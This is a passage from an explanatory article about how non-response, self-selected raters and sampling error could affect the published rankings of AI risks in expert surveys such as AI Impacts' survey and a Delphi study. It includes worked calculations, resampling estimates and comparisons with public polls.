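All these replies support the extinction estimates by making it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the 5% median, but they are much weaker evidence for the order of the risks. The researchers who had thought little about AI's social impacts could have given the same median for extinction and still ranked the eleven scenarios differently. AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published that group's ranking, although it should be easy to calculate from the anonymised answers.

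Some people may decline to respond because of which risks they consider important, though the evidence is slight. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their decision. Only 12 people used it, and two mentioned consequences they feared from such research, including that "long-term" risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Someone with that view would probably rank economic inequality well above a misaligned AI system.

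Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts drew its survey sample from six venues that didn't include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish at those conferences might rank biased systems or inequality higher, but even a 100% response rate wouldn't include them, because they weren't invited.

### What the missing 85% could change

A simple calculation shows how much the non-respondents could matter. Let $r$ be the share of people who answer, $g$ one risk's lead over another among them, and $h$ the same risk's lead among everyone else. The lead in the whole group is

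$$G = r\,g + (1-r)\,h$$

It disappears when $h = -\frac{r}{1-r}\,g$, which means that the non-respondents prefer the other risk by that amount. For a lead of 10 points among respondents, this gives:

| Share who answer | Opposite lead among the rest that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 points |
| 15% | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 95% | 190 points, which is impossible |

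The last row shows why drop-out in 2023 is a minor problem. Non-response is a much bigger concern in the 15% row. Among the AI researchers, false information led manipulation of public opinion by 7 points (86% to 79%). If the researchers who didn't reply favoured manipulation by only 1.2 points, the two would tie overall.

This calculation shows that non-response could cancel a 10-point lead, but not how likely that is. Non-respondents would have to favour the other risk by 1.8 points while respondents favour the first by 10, a gap of 11.8 points between the two groups. A low response rate increases the effect of such a gap on the result but doesn't cause the gap.

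Nor does every difference between the groups affect the order. Suppose half of all researchers are generally worried about AI and half are calm, and the worried half reply twice as often:

| Share concerned about | Misuse | Misalignment | Lead of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Calm researchers | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| All researchers | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
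| Those who reply | 67% | 47% | 20 points |

The survey overstates both concerns by 7 points, so their order and the gap between them are still exactly right. In real responses, the gap might shrink, because concern about a risk that already worries nearly everyone has little room to rise. But general worry will not reverse the order if it raises concern about both risks in the same way.

Selection tied to one source can reverse it. Take the same 60% and 40%, but suppose that the two concerns are unrelated and that people concerned about misalignment are $k$ times as likely to reply as everyone else. Misuse stays at 60% among respondents, while misalignment rises to

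$$\frac{0.4k}{0.4k+0.6}$$

At $k = 1.5$, misalignment reaches 50% but is still behind. It ties at $k = 2.25$ and leads with 67% at $k = 3$.

In the discussion below the AI Impacts announcement of the survey, one commenter thought it implausible that an invitation about AI progress would have even a twofold effect, because the largest demographic differences were only about 1.5-fold. The commenter also argued that nonresponse distorts the level of any one answer more than it distorts comparisons between questions, such as which risks researchers take more seriously. That is right for selection by general worry, but comparisons don't remove selection by which risks people care about, as with the person who objected to the focus on long-term risks.

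If safety-minded researchers replied too often, as suspected, the survey should have overstated concern about misalignment. Yet the two misalignment scenarios ranked seventh and tenth of eleven. Correcting for this bias would probably push them even lower, so false information's lead over misalignment is one of the survey's more reliable results.

Other kinds of selection could more easily change the order of the scenarios near the top, though the known demographic gaps are probably too small to change it much. About 10% of the researchers were women, so at 66% of the average reply rate they would make up roughly 7% of respondents. Even if the gap between two risks were 30 points larger or smaller among women than among men, weighting women back up to 10% would change the overall gap by only about one point. People in industry are a larger group with a lower reply rate, so reweighting for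 them could matter more.

A better test would vary the response rate itself. AI Impacts could randomly offer some researchers more money and compare the rankings from the high-response and low-response groups. If the order stayed the same as the rate rose from 15% to 30%, we could more reasonably assume that the remaining 70% would rank the risks similarly. This test requires the extra money to raise the response rate, but Grace wrote under the announcement that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered it.

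### How often the leader would stay first

Even if non-respondents had the same views as respondents, chance would affect the results. In the AI Impacts survey, false information led by 7 points. With 1,345 people rating the scenarios, the standard error of that lead is at most 1.6 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

The Delphi averages are much less certain, because only part of a 272-person panel scored each risk and those who did disagreed sharply about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities lies entirely inside the one for weapons and cyberattacks. The two averages differ by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance, although overlapping intervals don't always mean that.

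Resampling turns this uncertainty into a range of possible ranks. An analyst draws 272 experts at random from the panel, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates each risk's average from this sample and ranks the risks. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often each risk comes first, second and so on. Each expert's answers are kept together because someone who gives high probabilities to one risk may do the same for others.

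The published intervals allow a rough version of this without the individual answers. The last column below treats the five averages as independent and normally distributed:

| Risk | 95% interval for probability of catastrophe | How often it would come first of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 16.9% to 26.4% | 47% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 15.1% to 27.5% | 40% |
| Power centralization | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
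| Competitive dynamics | 12.0% to 21.6% | 2% |
| False information | 8.9% to 18.1% | Under 1% |

Dangerous capabilities has the highest average but would come first in fewer than half of resamples. Power centralization would come first in about one resample in nine and last of the five in about one in twelve. The bottom of the table is more certain, since false information would almost never come first. If misalignment, at about 17%, were added, the leading sources would come first slightly less often.

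The experts' picks of their top concerns have a similar problem, and fewer experts may have answered than the paper states. Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts answered this question, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives the 21.6% they report for two of the risks. The largest panel that fits all five leading percentages is 213, almost the same as the 214 experts who finished the third round. If 213 is right, 57 people picked weapons and cyberattacks and 50 picked power centralization. If four people had switched from weapons to power centralization, the order would have reversed. Assuming the picks are independent, weapons would rank first among the leading five in roughly two-thirds of resamples.

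A survey report could therefore list weapons and cyberattacks as probably first, or place it in a leading group, without claiming that every position is meaningful. Resampling can't justify a stronger claim, because it shows how much the ranking depends on which volunteers were in the panel, but not how people who never volunteered would have answered.

### Different experts for different risks

The researchers checked that the Delphi experts had relevant experience or publications in AI risk generally, but let them decide which risks they knew enough about to score. As a result, 125 people scored misalignment, 120 dangerous capabilities, 84 weapons and cyberattacks, and only 34 environmental harm.

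This can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the order. In this invented example, security specialists give higher probabilities than economists do, but both groups consider risk B more likely than risk A:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 24% | 30% |
| Economists | 6% | 12% |

If only the security specialists score A and only the economists score B, A averages 24% and B 12%, so A ranks first in the survey even though no respondent would put it first.

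The real groups overlap, but the published totals don't show by how much. Anywhere from none to all 84 of the people who scored weapons could also have scored dangerous capabilities. An analyst with the public data could compare the two risks using only the people who scored both. Because the average expert scored about eight risks, a statistical model could also compare all 24 at once:

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

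Here $y_{ij}$ is the probability of catastrophe that expert $i$ gives to risk $j$, $a_i$ is that expert's general tendency to answer high or low, $b_j$ is the risk's own level and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. Ranking the risks by $b_j$ would remove the advantage a risk gets when the experts who score it are generally pessimistic. It wouldn't remove any extra alarm experts feel about their own field, which Saeri and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Measuring that alarm would require some experts to score risks outside their field as well.

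Each answer also has more influence on the average in a small group. Environmental harm had 34 raters, so one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% would raise its average by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for misalignment. Environmental harm tied for the highest probability of catastrophe when experts assumed mitigations, and a couple of unusual answers could have put it there.

The AI Impacts survey avoids this problem by asking the same people about all eleven scenarios, but this means many respondents were rating dangers outside their expertise, such as engineered viruses.

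### Where two populations answered the same question

Comparisons between AI researchers, risk specialists, forecasters and the public are most reliable when the groups answer the same question, which rarely happens. The closest match on particular harms comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who gave AI researchers a list of possible negative effects on people's lives from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among the researchers.

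The two groups chose the same leading harms even though 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. This fits the distinction between general worry and selection tied to one source. However, the researchers answered a year later and came from around the world, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues when they checked the British researchers separately.

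The match also depends on the list. When the same researchers answered an open question about the one thing that most worried them, privacy, the leading category closest to use of data without consent, ranked behind eight others at 4.0%. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, and only 3% named existential risk. About 13% of the researchers in the analysis left this question blank, compared with an average of 4% for most questions in the AI Impacts survey. If those who left it blank had favoured incorrect or inappropriate use over malicious use by about 5 percentage points, the two categories would have tied.

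In the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers were, for example, less concerned than the public about explaining what AI systems produce.

Pew Research Center also asked AI experts and the American public some of the same questions, and most people in both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information and impersonation.

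The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also put the same question to several groups, but it asked only about the total risk of extinction from AI. Grace and colleagues list medians of 3% for AI experts, 2% for nuclear and biological risk experts, 4.75% for existential risk specialists, and 0.38% for superforecasters. The intervals for the three expert groups overlap, and the 4.75% figure comes from only 15 people.

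Similar results can also come from different questions. False information ranked first among the AI researchers, at 86%, and misleading deepfakes were the most common concern in a 2023 YouGov poll of the public, at 85%. The two lists contained different alternatives, so the similar percentages don't show that the groups would agree on a full ranking. None of these surveys gave the public or risk specialists AI Impacts' eleven scenarios, or gave AI researchers in general the Delphi study's 24 risks.
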